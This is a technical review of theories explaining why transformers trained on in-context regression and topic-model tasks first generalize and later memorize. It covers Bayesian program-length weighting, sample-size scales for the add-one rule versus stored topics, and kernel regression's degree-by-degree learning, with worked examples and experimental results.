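From 16 to 256 tasks, the step with the lowest loss grows roughly as M^0.9, slightly slower than linearly. This is consistent with the faster-than-linear growth of N*, because the lowest loss comes before the two predictors have equal weight. The learning rate also increased steadily over the first 50,000 steps, so later steps changed the model's parameters more than earlier ones. Measured by accumulated learning rate, the time of lowest loss grows by a factor of about 130 over the same range, much faster than linearly.

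The theory implies that networks should always end up memorizing, yet those trained on 362 or more tasks stayed near ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations but reach no firm conclusion. The network may not be able to store that many tasks accurately, or it may need more training. Near the threshold, though, novel-task loss was lowest at around 30,000 of the 150,000 steps, which left plenty of time for it to rise. The network may also become less able to change. At about that stage λ fell in all the networks, and earlier work had found that many weights collapse during a similar fall.

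### File size as a measure of complexity

Compressed file size is easy to measure, but it may not reflect how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement. Wurgaft and colleagues leave the PyTorch library out of the files because both predictors use it, so inverting a matrix for ridge regression takes one short line of code. A transformer has to do that calculation with its own layers.

The measure clearly failed in one case, classification with 16-dimensional items and few tasks. There the two predictors have similar losses and similar file sizes, so the formula gives neither a clear advantage, but the transformers memorized, presumably because storing a few labels is much easier for them than learning to copy. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in the three affected settings. This improved the fit, although the formula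 still gave memorizing too little weight at some low task counts.

This correction undermines the idea that the complexities are independent inputs. A better measure would have to give each predictor's complexity in a transformer without relying on which one the transformer learns. The local learning coefficient depends on the architecture, but so far Carroll and colleagues can measure it only for solutions that a network has already reached.

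### Does a close fit identify the cause?

The formula describes entire training runs with only three fitted numbers per map. Giving every combination of M and N its own weight, as an earlier method did, would take more than 900. The losses of the two predictors are calculated directly, without any fitting.

Still, the points held back for testing come from the same maps as the points used for fitting. They show that the formula interpolates well, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform on new task counts or much longer training. The theory predicts a sigmoid shape for each run, to which Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curve with three new constants per run. One of these set the final height, which should be 1 under the theory.

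The formula also gives the same p for every random seed, so it implies that networks near M* are halfway between the two predictors. In the classification experiments described earlier, however, runs near the threshold mostly ended up on one side or the other. The maps cannot show such a split because they include only one network per task count.

A bigger concern is that different mechanisms could produce the same curve. Turnbull and Simon get transient generalization from kernel regression, which has no circuits and no prior over programs. It learns the simpler parts of the memorizing predictor first, and those parts happen to resemble ridge regression. On that account, generalization is incomplete memorization, so there are no separate predictors to weigh. Singh and colleagues found a partly shared circuit in their transformers, which doesn't fit a model with two separate predictors either.

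Wurgaft and colleagues say that their account does not explain how a network's weights implement the tradeoff. They see this generality as an advantage, because transient generalization also occurs in their one-layer transformers trained on urns, which never form the copying circuits that explain it in classification. That is a good reason to look for a common cause. But most of the explanations say that networks learn simple solutions first and accurate ones later, so a good fit to a formula built on that idea does not show which explanation is right. It would be useful to fit the same formula to kernel regression. If it fitted equally well, its success with transformers would not be evidence that they weigh two predictors by program length.

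α, β and γ have to come from a trained network, so the formula also can't predict how much data a new problem needs. Cagnetta and Christensen's theory does predict this for urns.

### In what sense a generalizing network is Bayesian

The earlier dispute over whether to call in-context learning "Bayesian" was about which distribution of tasks to use as the prior. Wurgaft and colleagues add that the answer also depends on what we assume about the learner. A Bayesian learner with a strong prior for simple predictors and limited evidence from training should rely on the generalizing predictor for a while, despite its higher training loss. They cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian under these constraints.

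Calling the network "Bayesian" is a weaker claim here than in the original debate. The prior and the speed of learning contain constants fitted to the network's behaviour, so many kinds of behaviour would count as Bayesian for some choice of constants. The claim still rules out some behaviour, such as stopping partway towards memorizing, which Wurgaft and colleagues accept that their current assumptions don't explain.

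Carroll and colleagues apply the term to training instead of to the prompt. Bayesian inference over the weights would eventually favour memorizing at every finite M, so they describe a network that never leaves ridge regression as a possible case of "non-Bayesian pre-training". Such a network's answers to a prompt can be Bayes-optimal for the continuous task distribution even though its training did not follow Bayes' rule.

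Other researchers test whether a model's predictions are consistent with any prior at all. If the order of the examples doesn't matter, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of its later predictions over the data it expects to see, a requirement called the martingale condition. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that language models violate it.

The weighted average of Wurgaft and colleagues is not fully Bayesian either, because p stays fixed while the network reads a prompt. A fully Bayesian average would also use the prompt as evidence about which predictor to trust. In the earlier example, the stored tasks are w = +1 and w = −1 and the noise variance is 0.25. If a prompt contains ten copies of the pair x = 1, y = 0.5, its labels are about 41 times as probable under the continuous distribution as under the two stored tasks.

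If p is 0.9 after training, the fixed weights give an estimate of about 0.95 for w. Updating p on the prompt lowers it to 0.18 and lowers the estimate to about 0.58, much closer to 0.5. Longer prompts from this new task would lower p further, so a learner that updated its weights this way could memorize the pretraining tasks and still generalize from a long enough prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to prompts from pretraining tasks, and they name novel tasks as an important next step.

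## Sample sizes for generalizing and memorizing in a topic model

Cagnetta and Christensen study the urn problem to which Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula, calling the urns topics and the balls words. They calculate from the data alone how many training examples each predictor needs.

A topic is a probability distribution over a vocabulary of V words. Cagnetta and Christensen draw M topics at random, with every possible distribution equally likely, and keep them fixed. To generate a document, they pick one topic at random and draw L words (tokens) from it independently. Here, N is the number of documents in a fixed training corpus, which a network can read many times. The worked example below uses one of their settings: V = 32, M = 512 and L = 128.

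### Recognizing a stored topic

The tokens are independent, so their order carries no information. A predictor only needs Cₐ, the number of times each word a has appeared so far. All topics are equally likely at the start, and Bayes' rule gives topic z the weight

γ_z = Πₐ p_z(a)^Cₐ / Σ_y Πₐ p_y(a)^Cₐ

where p_z(a) is the probability of word a under topic z. The memorizing predictor then gives word a the probability γ₁p₁(a) + … + γ_M p_M(a).

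Each token lowers the log odds of a wrong topic against the true one by, on average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two topics, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For two random topics, this divergence averages 1 − 1/V nats, or about 0.97 when V = 32, so one token typically cuts the odds of a wrong topic by a factor of about 2.6. The combined odds of all 511 wrong topics therefore drop to about one after log(511)/0.97 tokens, or between six and seven. Doubling the number of topics adds less than one token to that number.

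Cagnetta and Christensen prove that the loss from not knowing the topic falls exponentially with context length, at a rate that depends on the two most similar topics. The estimate of about log M tokens also relies on an assumption they do not prove, that most pairs of topics are about equally different. The estimate agrees with the losses they computed for 32 to 8,192 topics.

### Adding one to every count

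The generalizing predictor has to handle a topic that it has never seen. If every distribution p is equally likely beforehand, its probability density after t tokens is proportional to Πₐ p(a)^Cₐ. The integral of this product over all distributions is proportional to

Πₐ Cₐ! / (t + V − 1)!

The probability that the next word is a equals the integral with one extra a in the counts, divided by the integral without it. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves

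probability of a = (Cₐ + 1) / (t + V)

This is the add-one rule, which extends Laplace's 18th-century rule of succession to more than two outcomes. If V = 32 and a word appears three times in the first ten tokens, the rule gives it a probability of 4/42, or about 10%. A word that has not appeared gets 1/42.

A topic has V − 1 free probabilities, and the rule has to estimate all of them from one document. Compared with a predictor that knows the topic, its excess loss is about (V − 1)/2t once t is much larger than V. This falls far more slowly than the exponential decline of the memorizing predictor. For shorter contexts the approximation is too pessimistic, but Cagnetta and Christensen also derive an exact formula. For V = 32 it gives these values, in nats:

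| Tokens read | Gain over uniform guessing | Excess over a known topic | (V − 1)/2t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.41 | – |
| 32 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 128 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

### How a corpus reveals its topics

To become the memorizing predictor, a learner must infer the M topics from its training documents. Cagnetta and Christensen first ask how well the best possible learner could do this. Their Bayesian learner is given M, V and the distribution the topics came from, but not the topics. It predicts by averaging the memorizing predictor over all possible sets of topics, weighted by how well each set explains the corpus. No other learner with the same data has a lower loss when averaged over random sets of topics.

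Let ε be this learner's extra loss per token compared with a predictor that stores the true topics. With logarithmic loss, ε measures information. The total extra loss on a new document equals the amount that the document reveals about the topics:

Lε = I(N + 1) − I(N)

Here I(N) is the mutual information between the topics and a corpus of N documents. A predictor that knew the true topics could learn nothing about them from the new document, so any surprise beyond that predictor's must come from uncertainty about the topics that remains after seeing the corpus.

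For a statistical model with k unknown parameters, I(N) is approximately (k/2) log N plus a constant. The error in each parameter shrinks as 1/√N, so the number of values that the data can tell apart grows as √N, and each parameter contributes ½ log N to the information. The M topics have k = M(V − 1) free probabilities. One more document adds about k/2N, which gives

ε ≈ M(V − 1)/(2NL) ≈ MV/(2NL)

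The extra loss depends only on x = NL/(MV), the number of training tokens per parameter, and is about 1/(2x). Cagnetta and Christensen therefore place the onset of memorizing at x = 1, which corresponds to N = MV/L.

A simpler argument gives the same result. A corpus contains about NL/M tokens from each topic. If documents are long enough to sort by topic, learning a topic from its tokens is the same problem as learning within a document using the add-one rule. Substituting t = NL/M into (V − 1)/(2t) gives M(V − 1)/(2NL).

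Cagnetta and Christensen prove this law for fixed M, V and L as N goes to infinity, if the documents are long enough to determine the topics. Three tokens per document are enough when M is at most V, and five are enough when M is at most V(V + 1)/2. For V = 32 the second bound is 528, so five tokens are enough for the example with 512 topics.

In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024) had already split the error in a similar way, into an irreducible part, a part from learning across training sequences, and a part from inference within one sequence. In the topic model, these correspond to the randomness of the words, the extra loss ε, and the loss from having to recognize the topic. Cagnetta and Christensen add the competition with a second predictor.

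### When the add-one rule becomes learnable

The ideal Bayesian learner generalizes from the start, so it cannot show when generalization appears. Even with no training documents, its best prediction is the add-one rule, which follows from the distribution of topics. A transformer starts without information about that distribution and has to learn the rule from the corpus.

Cagnetta and Christensen therefore switch to a second learner, which fits a linear map. The add-one rule is linear in the counts, apart from the final division that makes the probabilities sum to one. It belongs to the family of predictors whose probabilities are proportional to AC + b, where C is the vector of counts, A is a V × V matrix and b is a vector. For the add-one rule, A is the identity matrix and every entry of b is one. The family has V² + V − 1 free parameters, almost all of them in A.

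If the family contains the true distribution, fitting k parameters to N documents adds about k/(2N) to the loss on a new document. Near the best parameters, the loss is approximately quadratic, and the variance of the fitted values around the optimum shrinks as 1/N. This variance is proportionally smaller in directions where the loss curves more steeply, so every direction adds the same amount, 1/(2N). The linear map has about V² parameters, so for documents of L tokens the penalty per token is about V²/(2NL).

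The rule is worth using once this penalty is smaller than its benefit. Let G be the average gain of the add-one rule over uniform guessing across all positions in a document. The generalizing rule should then appear at about

N = V²/(2LG)

This scale does not depend on M, because the add-one rule is the same however many topics there are.

### The two scales in numbers

For V = 32 and L = 128, averaging the exact gains over the whole document gives G = 0.232 nats. The exact formula is necessary because the paper's approximation for long documents is negative at these sizes. The generalizing scale is 1,024/(2 × 128 × 0.232), or about 17 documents. With 512 topics, the memorizing scale is 512 × 32/128 = 128 documents. Between these two scales, a network should follow the add-one rule on both familiar and new topics.

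The generalizing scale comes first if V²/(2LG) is smaller than MV/L, which simplifies to

M > V/(2G)

In the example this threshold is about 69 topics. Cagnetta and Christensen write the condition as M much greater than V/(2G), since neither scale marks a sharp boundary. Changing only the number of topics gives:

| Topics M | Generalizing scale (documents) | Memorizing scale (documents) |
|---|---|---|
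| 32 | 17 | 8 |
| 69 | 17 | 17 |
| 512 | 17 | 128 |
| 4,096 | 17 | 1,024 |

Above the threshold, the range of corpus sizes that favours generalizing widens in proportion to M. Below the threshold, a network can learn the topics before the add-one rule becomes useful, so no generalizing phase should appear.

This threshold differs from M* in the other models because it only determines whether a generalizing phase exists. The predictor a network learns also depends on the size of its corpus. With N documents, the switch between predictors is at M* = NL/V, which would be 4,000 topics for 1,000 documents. M* is proportional to the amount of data, as in the gate model of Chan and colleagues.

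Longer documents lower the threshold V/(2G), because they give the add-one rule more words to count and so raise its gain G. For V = 32, the threshold falls towards 39 topics as the document length L grows. In Nguyen and Reddy's classification problem, longer prompts raise the threshold instead. When documents are much shorter than the vocabulary, words rarely repeat and G is only about 0.19 L/V. The threshold is then about 2.6 V²/L, or roughly 26,000 topics for a vocabulary of 1,000 words and documents of 100 tokens.

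Memorizing only begins at 128 documents. A corpus of that size can contain at most 128 of the 512 topics. The formula for ε gives 0.48 nats at this point, more than the 0.41-nat gap between uniform guessing and full knowledge of the topic, so the 1/(2x) law can hold only for larger corpora.

The two scales also use different criteria, because Cagnetta and Christensen compare the penalty with the gain for the add-one rule but not for the memorizing predictor. Over a whole document, the add-one rule loses about 22 nats by not knowing the topic, while the memorizing predictor loses about log 512, or 6 nats. The memorizing predictor's advantage is therefore 16 nats, or about 0.13 nats per token. The formula for ε falls to that level at around 500 documents, roughly one per topic. Using the same criterion for both predictors would therefore lengthen the generalizing phase, so the order of the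 two phases in this example doesn't depend on the choice of criterion.

### Tests on one-layer transformers

Cagnetta and Christensen trained transformers with one attention head, one feed-forward block and about 50,000 to 3 million parameters. For each combination of V, M, L and N, they chose the network width, batch size, learning rate and training length that gave the lowest loss on fresh documents from the training topics. They averaged results over four runs per combination, each with its own topics, corpus and starting weights. They used no weight decay and no dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

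They also used early stopping, taking each network from the point in training where its loss on the fresh documents was lowest. Their learning curves therefore compare different networks, each trained on a corpus of a different size, whereas most of the experiments described earlier followed a single network through training. When the novel-task loss rises along one of these curves, it shows that generalization is transient as the amount of data increases, rather than with longer training.

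To compare problems of different sizes, they rescaled the loss on training topics so that uniform guessing scored 1 and the memorizing predictor scored 0. The curves for 12 combinations of V and M were far apart when plotted against N, but fell onto a single curve that declined as 1/x when plotted against x = NL/(MV). Varying the document length from 128 to 512 tokens, with V = 128 and M = 16, gave the same result. This agreement involves no fitted constants and confirms the scale and the rate of decline, but the curves would also coincide if every transformer needed, say, twice as much data as the ideal learner.

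When there were many topics, the novel-task loss behaved as predicted. It first fell with the loss on training topics, then rose steeply near x = 1 while the loss on training topics kept falling. With 512 topics, the transformer first approached the add-one rule's loss on documents from both training and new topics, then specialized to the training topics. Another network, trained with 32 topics and a vocabulary of 64, matched the memorizing predictor on training topics but did worse than uniform guessing on new ones.

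To test the generalizing scale, Cagnetta and Christensen rescaled the corpus size by V²/(LG) instead. The first part of the novel-task loss curves then coincided across different vocabulary sizes, numbers of topics and document lengths. They evaluated each network at the point where its novel-task loss was lowest, which requires access to new topics. But the early decline in loss on training topics also coincided under ordinary early stopping, so the result does not depend on that choice.

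The novel-task loss no longer rose near x = 1 when measured at the best point in each run. Networks with enough data to memorize had therefore generalized well at some other point in training, presumably earlier. This suggests that the same switch happens within a single run. The theory cannot predict when, since it does not include training steps, and Cagnetta and Christensen leave the training dynamics for later work.

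### From a linear map to a transformer

The argument is weakest where it uses a fitted linear map to predict a transformer's behaviour. Cagnetta and Christensen prove the penalty of k/2N for a fitted family under conditions that they list, and say that it is not proved for a trained transformer. One of the conditions fails even for the linear map, because the training documents come from M fixed topics, for which the best predictor is not linear. The family does contain the correct distribution for documents on new topics, but the mismatch with the training documents disappears only as M goes to infinity.

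It is also unclear which of a transformer's parameters to count. Even the smallest network had about 50,000, and counting them all would make the penalty at 17 documents about 11 nats per token, more than three times the loss of uniform guessing. But a learner that treated all words alike would need far fewer than V² parameters. Swapping two words in the vocabulary should swap their predictions, and this symmetry leaves only two free numbers in the linear map. A network with the symmetry built in could learn the add-one rule from very little data.

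Counting V² parameters means assuming that the network learns separately how each word affects the probability of every other word. That is plausible for a transformer that starts with an unrelated random vector for each word. Cagnetta and Christensen appeal to a bias towards simple functions, since the add-one rule is linear in the counts while the memorizing predictor is exponential in them. The best evidence for V² is that the experimental curves coincide when rescaled by it. Repeating the experiment with a network that treats all words alike would be useful, because the generalizing scale should then drop sharply.

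Very few topics cannot produce the add-one rule, for a separate reason. The memorizing predictor always outputs a mixture of its M topics, so changes in the counts can move its prediction in at most M − 1 independent directions, while the add-one rule's prediction can move in V − 1. A network that closely follows the memorizing predictor can therefore imitate the add-one rule only if M is at least V. In the example, this minimum is 32 topics, about half the threshold of 69.

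### Comparison with spectral methods

Statisticians usually learn topic models with spectral methods, which recover the topics from how often words occur together. The simplest method estimates the V × V matrix of probabilities for pairs of words in the same document. If M is at most V, this matrix has rank M and its eigenvectors span the topics. The frequencies of word triples then separate the topics within that span.

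Most of the relevant eigenvalues are small, of order 1/(MV), and estimating the matrix from n independent pairs introduces random errors of order 1/√(nV). These eigenvalues can be distinguished from the errors only when n is at least of order M²V, so doubling the number of topics requires four times as much data. The ideal Bayesian learner needs only twice as much, and so did the trained transformers.

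Cagnetta and Christensen compare only the dependence on M, because n counts word pairs and a document of L tokens contains many of them. They derive the size of the eigenvalues from random matrix theory and bound the noise rigorously, but their rule for when an eigenvalue becomes detectable is heuristic. In simulations, the estimated eigenvectors became accurate at about the predicted number of pairs. When M is greater than V, the method needs groups of at least four words, and even the eigenvalue estimates are partly heuristic. The comparison suggests that transformers use more of each document than its pair frequencies.

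### Is memorizing inevitable?

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that transient generalization is inevitable as the corpus grows, unless something constrains the network or its training. For an ideal learner, this follows almost directly from the definitions. With M fixed and N unlimited, the corpus determines the topics, and storing them gives a lower loss than the add-one rule, so any learner that reaches the lowest possible loss must memorize them.

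The conclusion holds only if the model can represent the memorizing predictor, which linear attention cannot do. Memorizing must also have a lower loss than generalizing, and the item-label problem does not guarantee this. In Nguyen and Reddy's model of that problem, copying fades only under weight decay. This is almost the opposite of the claim that only regularization can preserve generalization.

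The data can also remove the preference for memorizing, as identical images did in Singh and colleagues' 2025 experiments. In the topic model, the preference weakens as the number of topics M grows. With V = 32 and L = 128, it nearly vanishes beyond a few billion topics, because a document contains only about 22 nats of information about its topic. A network could then memorize with little visible effect on its predictions.

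The kind of regularization matters too. Cagnetta and Christensen used early stopping, a form of regularization, but their networks still memorized the topics. They chose when to stop based on the loss on training topics, which memorizing those topics lowers. This kind of early stopping prevents a network from memorizing individual documents but encourages it to memorize topics. A limit on network size or on the weights could work differently, but Cagnetta and Christensen did not test one.

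In the 2023 image experiments of Singh and colleagues, only a moderate penalty on large weights preserved copying. With a stronger penalty, copying faded even though the network did not learn to recall labels. Competition between the generalizing and memorizing predictors therefore cannot be the only cause of transience.

The argument also assumes a fixed number of equally common topics. A topic that makes up a fraction f of the corpus has about fNL tokens, so it should be memorized once fNL exceeds V. Rare topics would therefore take much longer to memorize than common ones. If new topics keep appearing faster than the corpus can determine the old ones, memorizing may never take over. Singh and colleagues found a related effect in 2023 when they made the frequency of each character inversely proportional to its rank. Copying peaked much later and then declined more slowly, though with a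 much stronger skew it never emerged. They suggest that the many rare items in natural language may explain why nobody had reported this decline in large language models.

A regression result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that memorizing is inevitable. If the same count of data per parameter applied to regression, memorizing would begin when NL exceeds Md. A standard run by Raventós and colleagues, with 2^15 tasks in 8 dimensions, had about 7,800 examples per task coordinate, yet more data still moved the transformer towards ridge regression.

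A likely reason is that Cagnetta and Christensen removed limits on network size and training time that Raventós and colleagues left in place. They chose the network's width separately for each problem, finding that the best width grew with the number of topics, and trained until further training stopped helping. A network of fixed size trained on a fixed schedule may fail to store its tasks even when it has more than enough data to identify them, so its behaviour depends on which parts of the memorizing predictor it can learn first.

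## Kernel regression that learns low-degree terms first

Turnbull and Simon explain transient generalization with kernel regression, a learner whose order of learning can be calculated. Their explanation does not rely on competing subcircuits, as Nguyen and Reddy's does. Kernel regression can also represent the memorizing predictor, which linear attention cannot.

### Regression on fixed features

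Kernel regression predicts by similarity. A kernel K(z, z′) is a function that scores how alike two inputs are, for example exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2s²) with some fixed width s. The prediction for a new input z is a weighted sum of its scores with the N training inputs:

f(z) = **k**(**K** + δI)⁻¹**y**

Here **k** is the row of scores between z and the training inputs, **K** is the N × N matrix of scores among the training inputs, **y** is the column of training labels, and δ is a small penalty. For in-context regression, z is an entire prompt written as one list of (d + 1)L + d numbers, its label is the missing y, and N is the number of prompts in a fixed set.

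The same method is equivalent to ridge regression on a fixed list of features ψ(z), because K(z, z′) equals the inner product ψ(z)·ψ(z′). The list may be infinitely long, but training never changes it. Neural networks usually change their features as they train, which researchers call feature learning.

*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) explains a kernel's eigenfunctions intuitively. If we compute the features of many random inputs and find the directions in which they vary most, projecting onto one of these directions gives an eigenfunction, and the variance along it is the eigenvalue λ. Any function the kernel can fit is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions.

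How much of each component a given dataset teaches follows from a formula in Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), *The Eigenlearning Framework*. On average, the fitted function contains a fraction λ / (λ + κ) of a component's true weight. The number κ is the same for all components and solves

N = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ

With δ = 0, the fractions add up to exactly N, so the eigenfunctions compete for a fixed budget. Suppose a kernel has 10 eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 with eigenvalue 0.001. Solving for κ gives:

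| Samples N | κ | Fraction learned, λ = 1 | Fraction learned, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 99% | 9% |
| 900 | 0.00012 | over 99.9% | 89% |

The target function doesn't appear in this equation, so an eigenfunction with a large eigenvalue uses its share of the budget even if it contributes nothing to the target.

### The memorizing predictor, degree by degree

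For the kernels that Turnbull and Simon consider, the eigenfunctions are approximately polynomials in the prompt's numbers, and those of lower degree have larger eigenvalues. They find the eigenfunctions of a given degree by taking all polynomials of that degree, subtracting the part that lower-degree polynomials account for, and computing the principal components of the remainder.

The function to be learned is the memorizing predictor, because it gives the average training label for each prompt. Only a few kinds of polynomial contribute to it. Reversing the sign of every number in a prompt reverses the sign of the expected label, so even-degree polynomials don't contribute. The prediction is also linear in the final input x and doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

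The degree-1 term is μ·x, where μ is the mean of the M pretraining tasks. A kernel regression that has learned only this term makes no use of the examples and applies the average task to every prompt.

At degree 3 the main term is the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples, applied to x. Each product contains a label, an input coordinate and a coordinate of x, hence the degree. All examples in a prompt share one task, so their products reinforce each other in the sum, and its eigenvalue grows with L. If the tasks vary equally in every direction, the kernel's prediction after this stage is approximately

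f₃ = μ·x + L/(L + d + 1) × (u − μ)·x, where u = (d/L)(y₁x₁ + … + y_L x_L)

Here u is the same rough task estimate that linear attention uses, again with inputs of variance 1/d per coordinate. The factor in front scales u to give the best estimate of the true task. For random tasks and noiseless labels, a coordinate of u times the same coordinate of the true task averages 1, and the mean square of a coordinate of u is 1 + (d + 1)/L. Dividing the first by the second gives L/(L + d + 1).

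So at degree 3 the kernel has learned roughly as much as a linear attention layer can. With more data, it also learns polynomials of degree 5, 7 and higher, which multiply several copies of the sum together.

### Cumulants of the task set

The weights of these higher terms depend on the cumulants of the pretraining tasks. Cumulants describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, the third measures skewness, or lopsidedness, and the fourth measures kurtosis, which is how heavy the tails are compared with those of a normal distribution. The nth cumulant is the nth derivative, at t = 0, of the logarithm of the average of e^(tw).

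For a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, that logarithm is mt + vt²/2, so every cumulant beyond the second is zero. For the two tasks w = +1 and w = −1 used earlier, the mean is 0, the variance is 1 and the third cumulant is 0. When the mean is zero, the fourth cumulant is the average of w⁴ minus three times the squared variance, which here is 1 − 3 = −2. The two tasks therefore have the same first three cumulants as the standard normal distribution but a different fourth. When tasks are vectors, each cumulant becomes a table with one entry for every combination of coordinates.

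Turnbull and Simon show that the cumulant of order m first enters in full at degree 2m − 1, so skewness enters in full at degree 5 and kurtosis at degree 7. Sums over some of a cumulant's entries can enter earlier.

### Generalization as an unfinished fit

Ridge regression treats the tasks as normally distributed, so it has no terms from skewness, kurtosis or anything higher. Turnbull and Simon make the connection exact. In the memorizing predictor, replace the M stored tasks by a normal distribution with the same mean μ and covariance matrix C. The estimate becomes

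ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²C⁻¹)⁻¹(Xᵀ**y** + σ²C⁻¹μ)

If μ = 0 and C = I, this is the formula for ridge regression. The two optimal predictors therefore differ only because a finite set of tasks has a slightly wrong mean and covariance, and because its higher cumulants are not zero.

The claim about polynomial degree is only approximate. With inputs of variance 1/d, the matrix XᵀX is close to (L/d)I when the context length L is much larger than d. Inverting it then only rescales the estimate, and ridge regression reduces to the degree-3 term, so the generalizing predictor is approximately the memorizing predictor cut off at degree 3.

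This offers a simple explanation of why a model generalizes even though its training objective rewards memorizing. Kernel regression moves towards the memorizing predictor throughout training, and its early fit happens to work on new tasks. This generalization fades when the regression learns the terms specific to the M tasks.

Here, "cut off" means taking the best approximation of the predictor by polynomials up to degree 3, not dropping the later terms of its power series. For ridge regression with d = 2, L = 6 and σ² = 0.5, the shortened power series has a degree-3 coefficient that is 43% too large.

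### A small case in numbers

With d = 5 and L = 7, a prompt contains 47 numbers. Turnbull and Simon estimate that the kernel needs about L²d²/2 samples to learn the degree-3 term, or 49 × 25 / 2 ≈ 613. That is roughly the number of degree-2 eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues, and the kernel uses up samples on these first, although none of them helps to predict the label.

The factor L/(L + d + 1) is then 7/13, or 54%. For a new task w, the kernel's average estimate is 0.54w + 0.46μ. Even if μ is zero and the labels have no noise, the squared error on new tasks is 46% of the labels' variance. Ridge regression with a vanishing penalty would make no error, because seven noiseless examples are enough to determine five coordinates.

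Part of the shortfall comes from a degree-5 term that both optimal predictors contain. Learning it would capture a further L(d + 1)/((L + d + 1)(L + d + 3)) = 42/195, or 22%. But another degree-5 term, which depends on the skewness of the task set, has a larger eigenvalue. Unless the tasks have no skewness, the kernel therefore starts to memorize before it finishes generalizing.

The approximation improves slowly with longer prompts. At the standard settings of Raventós and colleagues, the degree-3 predictor would leave about 37% of the labels' variance unexplained, excluding label noise, compared with less than 4% for ridge regression. Their transformers matched ridge regression above the threshold, so they must have computed more than the degree-3 term. The exact statement about cumulants could still apply to these transformers.

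### The rise and fall without feature learning

Exact kernel regression requires inverting an N × N matrix, which limits the number of samples experiments can use. For d = 5, L = 7 and M = 16, the measured losses followed the theory up to 50,000 samples. The predicted rise in novel-task loss occurs at larger sample sizes, and Turnbull and Simon computed it from the equations out to 10¹² samples.

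To observe the rise directly, they used random-feature networks, which are two-layer networks that keep their random first-layer weights and train only the second layer. These networks approximate kernel regression and can train on a stream of new prompts, so N here is the number of prompts seen so far.

With d = 4, L = 5 and M = 8, the novel-task loss dropped below the memorizing predictor's between 10⁵ and 10⁶ prompts, and was lowest once the network had learned the degree-3 term. From about 10⁷ prompts, the network learned degree-5 terms and the loss rose again. Generalization was therefore transient even though this model cannot learn features or form new circuits.

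The sample estimate, L²d²/2, is less accurate, giving only 200 prompts for this network. Gradient descent on a stream of prompts is slower than an exact solution, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. In another experiment, with d = 4 and L = 4, Turnbull and Simon solved for the second layer exactly. The network still needed about 4,000 prompts to beat the memorizing predictor on new tasks, compared with an estimate of 128, and its error stayed well above that of ridge regression. Both experiments used a kernel without the even-degree functions that the estimate counts, which should have made learning easier. The formula seems more useful for showing how the required number of prompts grows with L and d than for predicting the number itself.

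### What more tasks change

In this theory, the number of tasks matters only because it changes the statistics of the task set. With M at or below d, the degree-3 term, like linear attention, misses directions the tasks do not span. Larger sets vary more evenly across directions. In the small case above, the 54% falls to 39% along a direction with half the average variance and rises to 67% along one with twice the average.

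More tasks also bring the distribution of the task set closer to normal. With M tasks, a typical entry of the third cumulant is about 1/√M, or 0.06 for 256 tasks and 0.008 for 16,384. The terms specific to memorizing shrink accordingly, so learning them helps less.

These changes are all gradual, and Turnbull and Simon do not derive a formula for M*. For any finite M, the kernel memorizes once it has enough data. Raventós and colleagues saw networks move towards ridge regression above M*, but those networks may still have been learning the terms that both predictors share.

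Turnbull and Simon also trained random-feature networks on M = 1 to 1,024 tasks, with d = 8 and L = 15. On new tasks, the networks did about as badly as the memorizing predictor up to M = 4. Their performance then got closer to that of ridge regression until about M = 64, without quite matching it. However, they stopped training when the loss on new tasks came within 0.01 of the value predicted for degree 3. The experiment therefore measures how well the networks perform at that stage for each M, but does not show how longer training would change the results.

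In a more surprising test, Turnbull and Simon used only four tasks in three dimensions. They adjusted the tasks to have mean zero and equal variance in every direction, so the tasks must form the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With L = 96, the degree-3 term captures 96% of a new task. The network began to generalize at about 10⁶ prompts and had still not memorized the four tasks at nearly 10⁹.

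This was a single run, and the theory implies that the network would eventually memorize the tasks, but it shows that d + 1 well-placed tasks can be enough. Panwar and colleagues found that transformers trained on two to eight random tasks never improved on new ones, but so few tasks cannot cover eight dimensions evenly. Training a transformer on nine evenly placed tasks would be a fairer comparison. The transformer might well memorize them quickly, since it can adapt its features to so few tasks.

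### Removing kurtosis from a transformer's tasks

Some evidence suggests that the same order of learning extends beyond fixed features. Karkada and colleagues trained ordinary multilayer networks on images and found that they learned polynomials in the order predicted for kernels, even when they learned features. Tong and Pehlevan (2024) found in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* that such networks, which have no attention, also switch from memorizing to generalizing as M grows. In regression with d = 8, these MLPs switched at a somewhat larger M than transformers did. They had trouble with long prompts, though, and failed to learn in context at all with more than 26 examples.

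Turnbull and Simon tested the role of cumulants in transformers directly. They trained 12-layer networks on 256 tasks, with d = 8, L = 16 and σ² = 0.25, for 300,000 steps of 64 prompts. They compared three sets of tasks, all with mean zero and equal variance in every direction:

| Task set | Skewness | Kurtosis | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | as drawn | as drawn | generalizes, then memorizes |
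| 128 vectors and their negatives | none | 30% of its starting value | generalizes for longer, then memorizes |
| 128 vectors and their negatives | none | almost none | generalizes until training ends |

They made the last two sets by numerically adjusting the 128 vectors until the fourth cumulant had the desired size. Including each vector's negative removes the skewness and all other odd cumulants.

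Every run used the same number of tasks, so that number cannot explain the differences. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the results depend on how close the tasks are to a normal distribution, not on how many there are. The comparison between the two symmetric sets is the clearest evidence, because the random draws differ from them in skewness as well as kurtosis.

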